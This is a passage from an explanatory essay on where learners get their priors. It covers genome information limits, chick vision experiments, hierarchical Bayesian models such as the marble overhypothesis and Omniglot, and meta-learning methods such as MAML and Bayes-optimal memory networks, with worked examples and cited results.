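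Later work found that these limits are too strict. David MacKay showed that mixing genes through sexual reproduction lets selection gather information faster, according to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*. Hledík and colleagues then proved a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the odds of what a population's genomes look like, compared with evolution by chance alone. The gain per generation is at most

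k × N × C

where N is the size of the population, k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C measures in bits how unequally individuals reproduce. The factor N is what the older limits lacked. Selection comes close to this bound only when it acts weakly on each of many genes. When it acts very strongly on a single gene, most of the effort goes into speeding up the gene's spread, and the old limits are about right.

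With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that allows at most 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this much accumulated, because some selection was surely strong and changing conditions undo earlier gains.

The limits matter most for uniquely human traits. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees perhaps 250,000 generations ago. Since then, selection could have added about 94 kilobytes at 3 bits per generation, or about 19 megabytes at 600 bits. These totals cover the whole body, not just the brain. Either amount is plenty for growing a larger cortex or adjusting some drives, but too small to hold much knowledge of the world. Vision and movement had far longer to evolve. Zador dates the first vertebrates to about 500 million years ago and the basic plan of the mammalian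 cortex to about 100 million, so an elaborate inborn prior is much more plausible for seeing than for reasoning.

### Animals raised in restricted worlds

Experiments that control everything a newborn animal sees can test whether seeing depends on such a prior. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University raises chicks in chambers where the only object is a virtual one on a screen. Chicks become attached to the first prominent object they see and try to stay near it, so which object they approach can show what they recognise. In a 2013 experiment, the object turned through only 60 degrees during the chick's first week. Wood then showed it from new angles beside an unfamiliar object, and the chicks could still pick out their own.

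In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what an animal moving around inside would see, and trained vision transformers, a general-purpose type of image network, on the recordings. The training used no labels and pushed each network to represent images similarly if they came close together in time. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles, so on this task they needed no more visual experience than the chicks.

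This weakens the case that chicks need detailed inborn knowledge of objects, at least to tell two objects apart. Chicks may still have such knowledge, since two learners can reach the same result from different starting points. The networks also started with a useful prior chosen by the researchers, the assumption that views close together in time show the same thing. The researchers then used labelled images to train a simple classifier to read out the networks' answers, whereas a chick needs no labels because its urge to approach the object is inborn.

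Other animals seem to be born with specific visual content. Zador cites monkeys that grew up without seeing any faces and still preferred faces when they first saw them. Evolution could have supplied a detector for faces while leaving most other objects to a general learning process.

### Parameters, hyperparameters or rewards

Engineers would sort these possibilities by whether evolution set a learning system's starting weights, its hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers or the size of each learning step), or the signals that measure how well it is doing.

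The best evidence that evolution supplies starting weights is behaviour that appears before an animal could have learned it, like the burrowing of deer mice. The compression experiments remove the objection that such skills couldn't fit in a genome. But they don't show that evolution stored such skills in the human cortex, and the idea fits humans less well because human babies are helpless for so long.

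Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have supplied hyperparameters (settings) and loss functions (the scores that training tries to reduce). Settings take up little space. Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, points out in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone* that the code for an eight-layer network is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one. This would help explain how the human brain grew so quickly with few genetic changes. Zador's evidence that different areas of cortex have similar wiring also fits this account. But Marblestone thinks a mouse's cortex is much like ours too, so the basic design alone wouldn't explain why people learn so much more than mice do.

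Marblestone proposes that evolution's main contribution was a large set of reward and loss functions. AI companies mostly train models on mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that the brain has many specific goals, which switch on in different areas at different ages and so work as a curriculum. These functions would also be compact, and Patel compares them to a thousand lines of computer code.

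But a genome can't contain the concept of a respected scientist, so how could evolution make someone care about that scientist's opinion? Marblestone's answer comes from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a "steering" part with inborn reactions. For example, the steering part might make a person flinch at anything small and dark that skitters towards them. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch a moment ahead, using whatever concepts the cortex has formed. Once the cortex has a concept of spiders, this predictor can respond to the word "spider", even though the word played no part in the evolution of the flinch. A crude inborn detector is thus linked to an abstract idea, and the learner gets a useful signal even in situations that wouldn't trigger the detector itself.

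The evidence for this comes mainly from maps of cell types in the mouse brain. Marblestone says that researchers have found many more unusual types in the steering regions than in the cortex. Inborn circuits need neurons that can recognise each other chemically, so this pattern is expected if evolution put most of its detailed instructions in the steering regions. However, these regions also handle reflexes and navigation, and a count of cell types doesn't show how much of the wiring produces rewards, let alone how many examples those rewards save. Marblestone calls the idea a "personal hunch" and says he doesn't know how the brain does it.

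A clearer reason why inborn signals might save data is that they can give feedback before a task is finished. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, explains that a language model working on a long task may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and that it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks that emotions hardcoded by evolution shape the human value function. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. One case recalled from memory is weak evidence, and it concerns making decisions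 more than learning. But Sutskever also claims that a system could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, and a gap in sample efficiency would reflect that kind of difference.

### Skills too recent for evolution

Sutskever nonetheless doubts that an inborn prior explains most of why humans learn so efficiently. He accepts that evolution gave us "a small amount of the most useful information possible", and that it probably gave us a lot for vision, hearing and movement. He says a five-year-old who has spent most of life indoors can already recognise cars well enough to drive, which could be due to evolution. But people also learn quickly and reliably in areas that "really did not exist until recently", especially mathematics and coding. He takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

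Sutskever argues against what he calls a "complicated prior", one full of content about particular subjects. His argument doesn't rule out that evolution produced the better learning method, which is also an inductive bias. The genome's size gives his argument some independent support, since a good general method takes far less space than knowledge of many subjects.

The usual reply is that mathematics and coding, though recent, rely on much older abilities. Geometry draws on a sense of space, arithmetic on a sense of number, and programming on language and planning. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Zador quotes, called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because much older knowledge of perception and movement supports it. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to use, so these probably suit human minds better than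 an arbitrary new subject would. A student who takes up programming at 18 has also had more than a decade of school.

This reply explains why a student's first hundred hours of programming are not really the start of their learning, but not why models still need so much practice after reading more mathematics and code than any student. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does very well after 100. He thinks current models are like the first student, but more extreme, and he expects the second to have the better career. When asked what the second student had before those 100 hours, he says only that such people have "it".

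He may be referring partly to schooling. Someone who has learned several subjects may also have learned what subjects tend to have in common, for example that a new notation usually follows consistent rules. A person can acquire that knowledge within one lifetime and use it as a prior when learning the next subject, so evolution didn't have to supply it.

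## How hierarchical Bayesian models learn their priors

A learner can get a prior from experience if it works out what is true of each case and, at the same time, what the cases have in common. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this with explicit probabilities. It infers the common pattern from the data, then uses that pattern as the prior for the next case.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some bags hold only black marbles and the others only white. They draw one black marble from another bag in the stack. One marble is normally weak evidence about a whole bag, but here it's reasonable to conclude that the rest are black too. This conclusion depends on the overhypothesis that each bag in the stack holds marbles of one colour. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses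 with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a model that learns this overhypothesis from the marbles.

### The levels of the model

With two colours, the model comes down to four lines, in which "~" means "is a random draw from":

- yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ). These are the observations. Out of nᵢ marbles drawn from bag i, yᵢ are black.
- θᵢ ~ Beta(αβ, α(1 − β)). This is the hypothesis about a single bag, where θᵢ is the share of its marbles that are black.
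- β ~ Uniform(0, 1). This is the average share of black marbles across the whole stack.
- α ~ Exponential, with a mean of 1. This describes how mixed the bags are. If α is small, almost every bag is nearly all black or nearly all white. If α is large, every bag has about the same mixture as the stack.

Each pair of values for α and β is an overhypothesis, because it determines which contents are likely for any bag. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of all the unknowns together, given the observations y:

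p(α, β, θ₁, …, θₖ | y) ∝ p(α) × p(β) × the product over all k bags of p(θᵢ | α, β) × p(yᵢ | θᵢ)

So each marble is evidence about both its own bag and the stack. To get a prior for a new bag, the model averages the Beta distributions for all possible pairs of α and β, giving more weight to the pairs the data support. An ordinary Bayesian model would keep α and β fixed and learn only about the separate bags.

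### What one black marble is worth

Suppose that after many single-coloured bags, half of them black, the learner settles on α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. Its prior for the next bag is then Beta(0.05, 0.05), which puts most of its probability very close to 0 and 1. With a Beta(a, b) prior, after k black marbles in n draws, the probability that the next marble is black is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

so a and b work like marbles that the learner has already drawn. After one black marble, the learned prior gives (0.05 + 1) / (0.1 + 1), or about 95%. A learner with a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), gets (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 67%. It reaches 95% only after 18 black marbles in a row, when the formula gives 19/20.

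The effect was even larger in a simulation by Kemp and colleagues. Their model was given 20 marbles from each of 20 single-coloured bags, then one black marble from a new bag, and it estimated that 99% of the new bag was black. A version with α fixed at 1 and β at 0.5 estimated 75%, and by the formula above it would need 49 black marbles to reach 99%.

The hierarchical model had already seen 400 marbles from other bags, much as a teenager brings years of experience to a first driving lesson. The learned prior can also mislead. If the new bag is half black and half white, the learner with the Beta(0.05, 0.05) prior is far too confident after one black marble that the next will be black. But a white marble on the second draw is enough to bring its prediction back to 50%.

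How much the model learns about the stack depends on how the marbles are spread over the bags. One marble from a bag gives no information about whether bags are uniform, but a second marble from the same bag does. When β is 0.5, the chance that the second marble matches the first is (1 + α/2) / (1 + α), which is 95% if α is 0.1 and 75% if α is 1. If the learner draws two marbles from each of 32 bags and every pair matches, that is about 2,200 times more probable if α is 0.1 than if α is 1. Kemp and colleagues found that drawing two marbles per bag is the best way to use 64 marbles to teach that bags are uniform. Drawing 32 from each of two bags gives precise knowledge of those two bags but only weak evidence about the rest. A learner that needs a good prior is therefore better off with a little data on many cases than with a lot of data on a few.

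People reason in a similar way. In a 1983 study, participants imagined meeting one member of an island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated that far fewer were obese, often explaining that skin colour is uniform within a tribe but weight varies. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* reports evidence that people choose experiments both to solve the current problem and to learn overhypotheses they can use in later ones.

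### Children's shape bias

By age two, children who hear a name for a new object tend to apply it to other things of the same shape, rather than the same colour or texture. This shape bias is an overhypothesis about words.

The psychologist Linda Smith and her colleagues showed in 2002 that children can learn the shape bias from very few objects. They gave 17-month-olds eight weeks of training with four invented categories, such as "zups". Each category had just two objects, which matched in shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The researchers then showed the children an object from a category they had never seen and asked them to pick another of the same kind from three choices. The children picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment. Children of 19 months don't normally do this. The training also increased the number of object names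 the children used.

Kemp and colleagues gave descriptions of the same eight objects to their model, and it also used shape to generalize new categories. An extended version learned to sort solid objects by shape and substances by material, without being given the number of kinds in advance.

However, the model doesn't account for everything the children did. When the experimenters trained children on the same pairs without naming them, the children did not apply the bias to new categories, though the model predicts that they should. Perhaps names have a special role, or perhaps the children didn't realise that the two objects in each pair belonged together. In another study, by Larissa Samuelson, training produced a shape bias in one group of toddlers but did not produce a material bias in another. Longer training might have worked, but the result suggests that children don't start out neutral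 between shape and material. If so, training on the eight objects may have strengthened an existing preference instead of creating one.

### The blessing of abstraction

A hierarchical model can learn what a group of cases has in common before it knows much about any particular case. Kemp and colleagues give an example in which two marbles are drawn from each of 32 bags. Twenty-two bags yield one black and one white marble, five yield two black and five yield two white. Two marbles leave the contents of any one bag very uncertain, but the 64 marbles together make it fairly clear that bags in this stack are mixed.

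*Learning a Theory of Causality* named this effect the "blessing of abstraction". Its model learned what caused what in several separate systems and, at the same time, a general theory of how causes behave. The model often learned the correct general theory before it had learned the causal relations in the separate systems. Learning both together was also almost as efficient as starting with the correct theory built in.

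This gives another explanation for knowledge that appears very early in life. If infants expect objects to be solid and hold together before they know much about any particular object, Kemp and colleagues point out that they might have learned this first, from many observations that were each hard to interpret, rather than been born with it. The effect can't explain knowledge that appears before any relevant experience, like the preference for faces in monkeys that had never seen a face. It also depends on the data, because a learner with many observations of only a few cases will learn the particulars first.

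### Learning a character from one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, applied the same approach to handwriting, which is more complex than bags of marbles. Their dataset, Omniglot, contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. In their main test, a person or program was given one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

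Their model, Bayesian Program Learning, represents each character as a small program for drawing it. To make up a new character, it chooses a number of strokes, builds each stroke from simple pen movements, and decides where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. To draw an example of that character, it runs the program with some variation in the movements and turns the resulting strokes into an image. To recognise a character, it searches for the programs most likely to have produced the first image, then checks how well they can explain each of the 20 candidates.

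The model learned its priors from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets and from recordings of people drawing them. These priors covered which pen movements are common, how many strokes characters tend to have and how much two drawings of one character differ. The model's error rate on the new alphabets was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people, 8.0% for a Siamese network (which is designed to compare pairs of images) and 13.5% for a standard convolutional network. The people answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so this doesn't show that the model is better than they are. Lake and colleagues also asked judges to tell the model's new drawings of a character from human ones, and the judges were right only 52% of the time.

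Later networks appeared to close the gap in recognition, but often on easier versions of the task. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed the results up to 2018. Many researchers had tested their networks on distinguishing characters from different alphabets, and created four times as many training characters by rotating the originals. Prototypical networks, which practise on thousands of small recognition problems, had an error rate of 4.0% under those conditions but 13.7% on the original task. The table below shows error rates for choosing among characters from the same alphabet.

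| Learner | 30 training alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated characters | 5 training alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | – | 4.2% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | – | 23.2% |
| Siamese network | – | 8.0% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 6.0% | 30.1% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | 1.5% | – |

The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that compares two images by switching back and forth between them, made fewer errors than the Bayesian model, but its training also included stretched and distorted copies of the images. The last column is closest to human experience, since most people know only one or a few alphabets. With five alphabets, the Bayesian model did almost as well as before, while the networks did much worse.

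### How much the modeller builds in

Bayesian Program Learning needs so few alphabets partly because its designers built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes and that a moving pen makes them. Lake and colleagues describe this causal knowledge as "prewired" and acknowledge that such assumptions are controversial. In Chollet's terms, much of the model's skill comes from its priors, and the designers supplied a large part of them. The same objection applies to game-playing programs that start with a theory of objects and goals.

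The experiments show roughly how much the model's learned and built-in knowledge each contribute. When the researchers disrupted what the model had learned about how drawings of one character vary, its errors rose from 3.3% to 11.0%. Learning therefore mattered a lot, but the impaired model still did better than the standard network trained on all 30 alphabets. Limiting the model to one stroke per character raised its errors to 14.0%, so the built-in idea that characters have parts was at least as important as what the model had learned about variation.

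An experiment with Chollet's ARC puzzles shows how much the choice of representation can matter. In *From Priors to Predictions*, Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the few examples that come with each puzzle. They represented the pictures as graphs, choosing what counted as a thing and which things were connected. When each coloured tile was a separate thing, connected to its neighbours, the network solved nine of 75 puzzles, all with simple local rules. One harder puzzle required recolouring small regions, and the network could learn this from four examples once the graph listed whole regions and their sizes. The rule depended on region size, so the researchers had supplied an important part of the solution by including it in the graph.

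Kemp and colleagues accept that no hierarchical model creates knowledge from nothing. Theirs starts with a prior on α, treats colour and shape as separate features, and learns from objects already grouped into categories. But they argue that each added level can make the starting assumptions simpler. The simple priors on α and β produce a complicated prior over all the bags together, which a modeller would otherwise have to write out by hand. With enough levels, the assumptions at the top may be general enough to be plausibly inborn. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* discusses a version of this view called "minimal nativism", in which a child starts with a hierarchical learning mechanism, some abstract knowledge and specialised ways of analysing what it perceives.

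Another reply is to give the learner a very general set of hypotheses. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, built a model whose hypotheses are all the programs that can be built from a short list of basic operations. These include joining two strings, taking the first character of a string, flipping a coin, and letting a program call itself. Shorter programs get a higher prior probability. Given example strings from an artificial language, the model searches for a short program that makes them likely.

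In one such language, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The model found a program that writes an a and a b, then flips a coin to decide whether to put another such string between them. Most of the languages it learned took few examples, often fewer than ten. For strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, it was almost perfect after about ten examples, while a learner that only memorised strings needed about 100,000 to score as well. A few examples are enough because each one is very unlikely under most programs, so a handful rules out nearly all programs. A simplified English grammar, using parts of speech instead of words, took a few hundred examples.

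Yang and Piantadosi respond to the objection that building in infinitely many programs is worse than building in one grammar. They cite Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that contains every possible book. Describing the whole library takes only a few words, but specifying one typical book in it takes many. This is a good answer to the worry about how much a genome would have to hold, because a list of basic operations is short.

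The efficiency of Yang and Piantadosi's model depends partly on the choice of operations, which determines which programs are short and so which languages the model learns quickly. One operation inserts one string into the middle of another, which makes it easy to describe sentences nested inside sentences. The model had trouble with strings that contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, and Yang and Piantadosi suggest that an operation for scrambling strings might help. In theory, switching from one general programming language to another adds at most a fixed length to any program, however long the program is. But a learner with only ten examples may not have enough data to make up for that added length.

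In *Another model not for the learning of language* (2022), the linguists Kodner, Caplan and Yang (a different Yang) object that the test looked only at each language's 25 most probable strings. They showed that a model that only tracks short runs of neighbouring symbols also scored well on several of the languages. Piantadosi and Yang answered convincingly in *Reply to Kodner et al* (2022) that those languages are simple enough for such a model, and that it fails on languages with nested patterns. The test does detect generalisation, since a learner that has seen ten strings can't get 25 right from memory. But it shows little about rare strings, and the Bayesian model's best programs still disagreed about some of those after 200 examples of the simplified English.

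The searches also took a lot of computing time, up to seven days for the simplified English. Even then, the model only approximately learned a small fragment of real English, the system of auxiliary verbs such as "has been". The Occam bound doesn't include computing time, so a very general prior can need little data and still take too long to compute with to be practical.

A narrow set of hypotheses builds much of the answer into the model, but broadening it makes the search much harder. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, note that Bayesian models with strong biases are usually too restrictive for realistic data, such as ordinary English text. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that neural networks can now acquire biases that once seemed to require hand-built symbols, especially if they train on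 many related tasks. The designer then no longer writes the prior directly but still has to choose or find the tasks that produce it.

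## How meta-learning gives priors to neural networks

In meta-learning, a neural network's prior comes from what its training tasks have in common. An outer loop adjusts the network so that an inner loop can learn each task from a few examples.

### Learning where to start

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, stores this common knowledge in the network's starting weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed it for any network that learns by gradient descent, the standard method of changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Write θ for the starting weights and Lᵢ(θ) for the network's error on task i. The algorithm repeats four steps:

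1. Draw a batch of tasks at random.
2. For each task, measure the error on a few examples and take one step away from the starting weights: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).
3. Test the adjusted weights θᵢ′ on new examples from the same task.
4. Change the starting weights to reduce the total error from step 3: θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′).

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, which lists how fast the error rises as each starting weight increases. α and β set how far each update moves the weights. Step 2 is the inner loop, and the whole cycle is the outer loop. Because step 4 uses the error *after* the inner loop has changed the weights, the starting weights only have to be a short step away from weights that perform well, and don't have to perform well on any task themselves.

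Finn and colleagues tested MAML on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to predict the whole curve from a few points. After one step of learning from five points, its average squared error was 0.67. They also trained a network on the same kinds of waves in the ordinary way, by having it learn to predict all of them at once. That network's error was 2.41 after one step and 2.19 after ten, compared with 0.35 after ten steps for the MAML network. When all the points came from one half of the range, the MAML network could still fill in the other half, so it had learned what sine waves look like.

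Both networks were trained on sine waves, but only the first could use that training to learn quickly. Different waves have different values at the same point, so ordinary training taught the second network little more than the average value. In experiments with simulated robots, ordinary pretraining sometimes gave a worse start than random weights. Training on related tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a useful prior, because the prior also depends on what the outer loop rewards.

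### Why starting weights act as a prior

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) showed that MAML performs approximate inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model. The starting weights are the mean of the prior, and the inner loop combines this prior with the data from one task.

A network with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose each task is to estimate a number from one noisy measurement, and the weight is the network's estimate. The starting weight is 10, the measurement is 14 and the learning rate α is 0.25. If the error is half the squared difference between the weight and the measurement, one step of gradient descent moves the estimate a quarter of the way to the measurement, to 11. A Bayesian learner would also arrive at 11 if its prior were a bell curve centred on 10 with a third of the variance of the measurement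 noise. Two steps move the estimate to 11.75, which matches a Bayesian learner with a wider prior.

Grant and colleagues explain that this match is exact for any linear model with squared error. Taking a fixed number of gradient steps from θ gives the most probable weights under a bell-curve prior centred on θ. The prior's width depends on the size and number of the steps and on the new task's inputs. For deep networks, the match is approximate.

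The outer loop then estimates the prior itself. If φⱼ stands for the weights suited to task j and xⱼ for its data, the probability of all the data X is

p(X | θ) = the product over all tasks j of ∫ p(xⱼ | φⱼ) p(φⱼ | θ) dφⱼ

This has the same structure as the marble model, with θ describing the stack and each φⱼ describing one bag. Choosing the θ that makes the data most probable is called empirical Bayes. The integral averages over every possible setting of the task's weights, which is impractical for a large network, so MAML uses only the setting the inner loop reached. That single setting doesn't reflect how uncertain the learner should still be after a few examples. Grant and colleagues added a correction for that uncertainty, which improved results on a standard test.

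Unlike an explicit prior, starting weights also lose influence as training continues, even without new data. In the example above, 20 steps of gradient descent on the same measurement would take the estimate to 13.99, almost erasing the prior. The Bayesian learner would stay at 11 until it received more data. A network with good starting weights therefore behaves as if it had a prior only if the inner loop stops early enough.

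### How many tasks it takes

MAML shows that a network can learn a prior, but not how much data this takes. Baxter (2000) derived bounds on this amount in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. He assumed that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed "environment", such as all the problems of telling one person's face from others. The learner receives n tasks, each with the same number of examples, and uses them to choose a set of hypotheses that should contain good solutions to future tasks too.

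For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed for each task grows no faster than

a + b/n

Here a is the number of examples a learner would need if it already had the right bias, and b measures how many biases it has to choose between. The n tasks share the work of supplying the extra examples needed to find the bias, so each task has to supply fewer of them as n grows. In Baxter's main example, the bias is a set of features, which are quantities a neural network computes from its input and then combines to give an answer. With k features and W weights to compute them, the formula becomes k + W/n.

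Suppose k is 10 and W is 10,000. Ignoring constant factors, a learner with one task needs about 10,010 examples. With 100 tasks it needs about 110 examples per task, and with 10,000 tasks about 11. Once it has learned the features, it needs about 10 examples for a new task.

However, the number of tasks required to guarantee that the features suit *new* tasks also grows in proportion to W. In this example, that means something like 10,000 tasks with 11 examples each, or 110,000 examples in total. A learner that started afresh every time would use that many on 11 tasks. Learning the features first therefore saves data if the learner will face a thousand more tasks, but not if it will face only five.

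These are upper bounds with large constants, so the trend is more useful than the figures. Baxter proved a matching lower bound on the examples needed per task for one type of network, which suggests that the trend is real. The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment, and only the average across them. If the lowest error the learner's hypotheses allow is 1% on average, it could still be 10% or more on up to a tenth of the tasks. Somebody must also first supply a family of possible biases that includes a good one. Baxter calls this family the learner's "hyper-bias".

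### Networks that learn without changing their weights

MAML's inner loop is still gradient descent. Another kind of meta-learning trains a network with a memory that carries information from one input to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network learns a new task only by updating its memory.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why such a network should come to behave like a Bayesian learner. Its simplest case is predicting coin tosses. For each training sequence, a program picks a coin's bias at random, with every bias equally likely, and tosses the coin ten times. The network is never told the bias. Before each toss it gives a probability of heads, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The network minimizes its average penalty by giving probabilities that match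 how often each result occurs.

Out of every 300 such sequences, about 150 start with heads, and in about 100 of those the second toss is heads too. So after one head, the network does best if it predicts heads with a probability of 2/3, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. Nobody has to apply the rule, because coins biased towards heads are already more common among the sequences that start with heads. The same reasoning applies after any series of tosses and to any mixture of tasks, so the mixture of training tasks is the prior. If the sequences came from the single-coloured bags of marbles instead, the best prediction after one black marble would be the 95% that the hierarchical model gives.

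The argument assumes that the network is large enough to represent the best predictor and that training finds it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens by training ten networks on each of 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten tasks involved predicting random draws, such as coin tosses or rolls of a loaded die. The other four involved choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player has to balance trying both against staying with the one that seems better. The trained networks' predictions and winnings were "virtually indistinguishable" from those of the optimal learner.

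Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with those of an optimal learner. To predict coin tosses optimally, a learner only has to remember the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers could accurately translate a network's memory into these counts, but translating the counts into the network's memory worked less well, probably because the network also kept unnecessary details, such as the order of the tosses. On the slot machines, even untrained networks had memories that resembled the optimal learner's, perhaps because they stored everything, so the matching behaviour is stronger evidence than the similar memories. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), experiments have since confirmed the result for transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

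Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex tasks, the network may be too small or training may not find the best solution. Optimal behaviour also differs from human behaviour. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that people avoid risk and unfamiliar odds in ways that an agent trained only to maximise its average reward does not. Agents in that study became sensitive to risk or unfamiliar odds only after the training method was changed.

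Meta-learning can also happen without being planned. Ortega and colleagues show that a network with limited memory, trained on one long stream of data, keeps returning to the same internal state. Each stretch between returns works like a separate task. Designers then have little control over what the network learns to do, which Ortega and colleagues call an open problem in AI safety.

### Experiments with invented languages

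McCoy and Griffiths used MAML to transfer a prior from a Bayesian model to a neural network. Their method, which they call distillation, samples many artificial languages from the Bayesian model's prior and trains the network's starting weights so that the network can learn each language from a few examples. Languages with a higher prior probability are sampled more often, so they have more influence on the starting weights.

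The resulting network learned new artificial languages from few examples, about as well as Yang and Piantadosi's program-searching model and much better than standard networks. Unlike that model, it could also learn from a large body of ordinary English. After training on English, it did better than a standard network on recursion, where one phrase sits inside another of the same kind, and on priming, where a recent sentence makes a similar structure more likely.

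Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that MAML doesn't give the network a prior in the usual sense. A Bayesian learner weighs every hypothesis by its prior throughout learning, while MAML only supplies favourable starting weights and leaves the training goal unchanged. They also found that the network overfits, fitting accidental details of its examples and generalising poorly to unseen data. One would expect overfitting if the inner loop ran long enough to remove the influence of the starting weights. But extra steps don't always cause overfitting, since the networks in the sine-wave experiment kept improving with them. The dispute is partly about the word "prior". The evidence of poor generalisation matters more, because it suggests that the network acquired only some of what makes the Bayesian model efficient.

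*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) addresses an older criticism of neural networks. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that thought is systematic, so anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", and that neural networks lack this ability. Griffiths and colleagues note that standard networks had not learned it even when trained on perfectly regular data.

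Lake and Baroni showed 25 people 14 examples of an invented language whose commands stood for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" meant a red circle, and "dax fep" meant three red circles. The participants then interpreted ten new commands, and got about 81% exactly right. Lake and Baroni also trained a transformer on 100,000 practice problems, each with its own rules and word meanings. Given the same 14 examples as input, the trained network got about 82% right without any change to its weights.

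The close match in accuracy is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni also trained the network to imitate people's mistakes. In a fifth of the practice questions, they replaced the correct answer with one based on a common human shortcut, such as translating every word into one circle. The experiment shows that a standard type of network can learn to combine new words systematically if it practises doing so, but not that people acquire the skill in the same way. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found another similarity to people, which Lake and Baroni didn't train for. Meta-trained networks, like people, learned a rule-based task better when related examples came in blocks instead of being mixed together.

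In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) studied how starting weights can hold a bias towards certain rules. They used very simple languages in which two numbers alternate, as in "5 42 5 42", and scored each network from 0 to 1 by how well its output matched the intended language. Transformers with random starting weights scored 0.062 after five updates, each using 100 examples. Those with MAML's starting weights scored 1.00 after a single update.

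They then treated all the weights of an adapted network as one long list of numbers. They took the list for the language "1 5", added the list for "2 6" and subtracted the list for "2 5". The result was a working network for "1 6", which had never trained on that language. Across 100 such combinations, the average score was again 1.00. This suggests that the bias lies partly in how the weights change as the network learns, because MAML arranges the starting weights so that changing a language's first number and changing its second move the weights in separate, reusable directions.

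Results were weaker for languages whose grammar also varied. In one case, LSTMs, an older type of network, averaged only 0.35. The average rose to 0.83 when Tenenbaum and McCoy tried several ways of describing the grammar and kept the best one for each network, though two of the ten networks did badly with every description. The pattern was much more reliable in meta-trained networks than in ordinary pretrained ones, but the experiments don't establish that it causes the fast learning.

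### Who pays for the outer loop

All these networks learned quickly only after extensive earlier training. The table compares the data used for one new task with the data used in the outer loop. In the character task, a network sees one drawing of each of five unfamiliar Omniglot characters and must then tell the characters apart. Finn and colleagues' network did this with 98.7% accuracy.

| Experiment | Data for one new task | Data in the outer loop |
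|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses (Ortega and colleagues) | Up to 10 tosses | 1 million tosses |
| Handwritten characters (Finn and colleagues) | 5 drawings | 1.9 million practice tasks |
| Invented language (Lake and Baroni) | 14 examples | 100,000 practice problems |

Even the outer loop's data can be counted in more than one way. The 1.9 million character tasks reused 24,000 drawings, some rotated. In the inner loop alone, the network processed 9.6 million images, or 400 for each original drawing.

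Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that meta-learning minimises the data needed for a new task but can require a great deal of training beforehand. Their coin network used a million tosses to learn a one-line rule: add one to the number of heads and divide by the number of tosses plus two. A programmer who knew the rule could have written it in directly. Meta-learning is more useful where nobody knows the rule but many related tasks are available.

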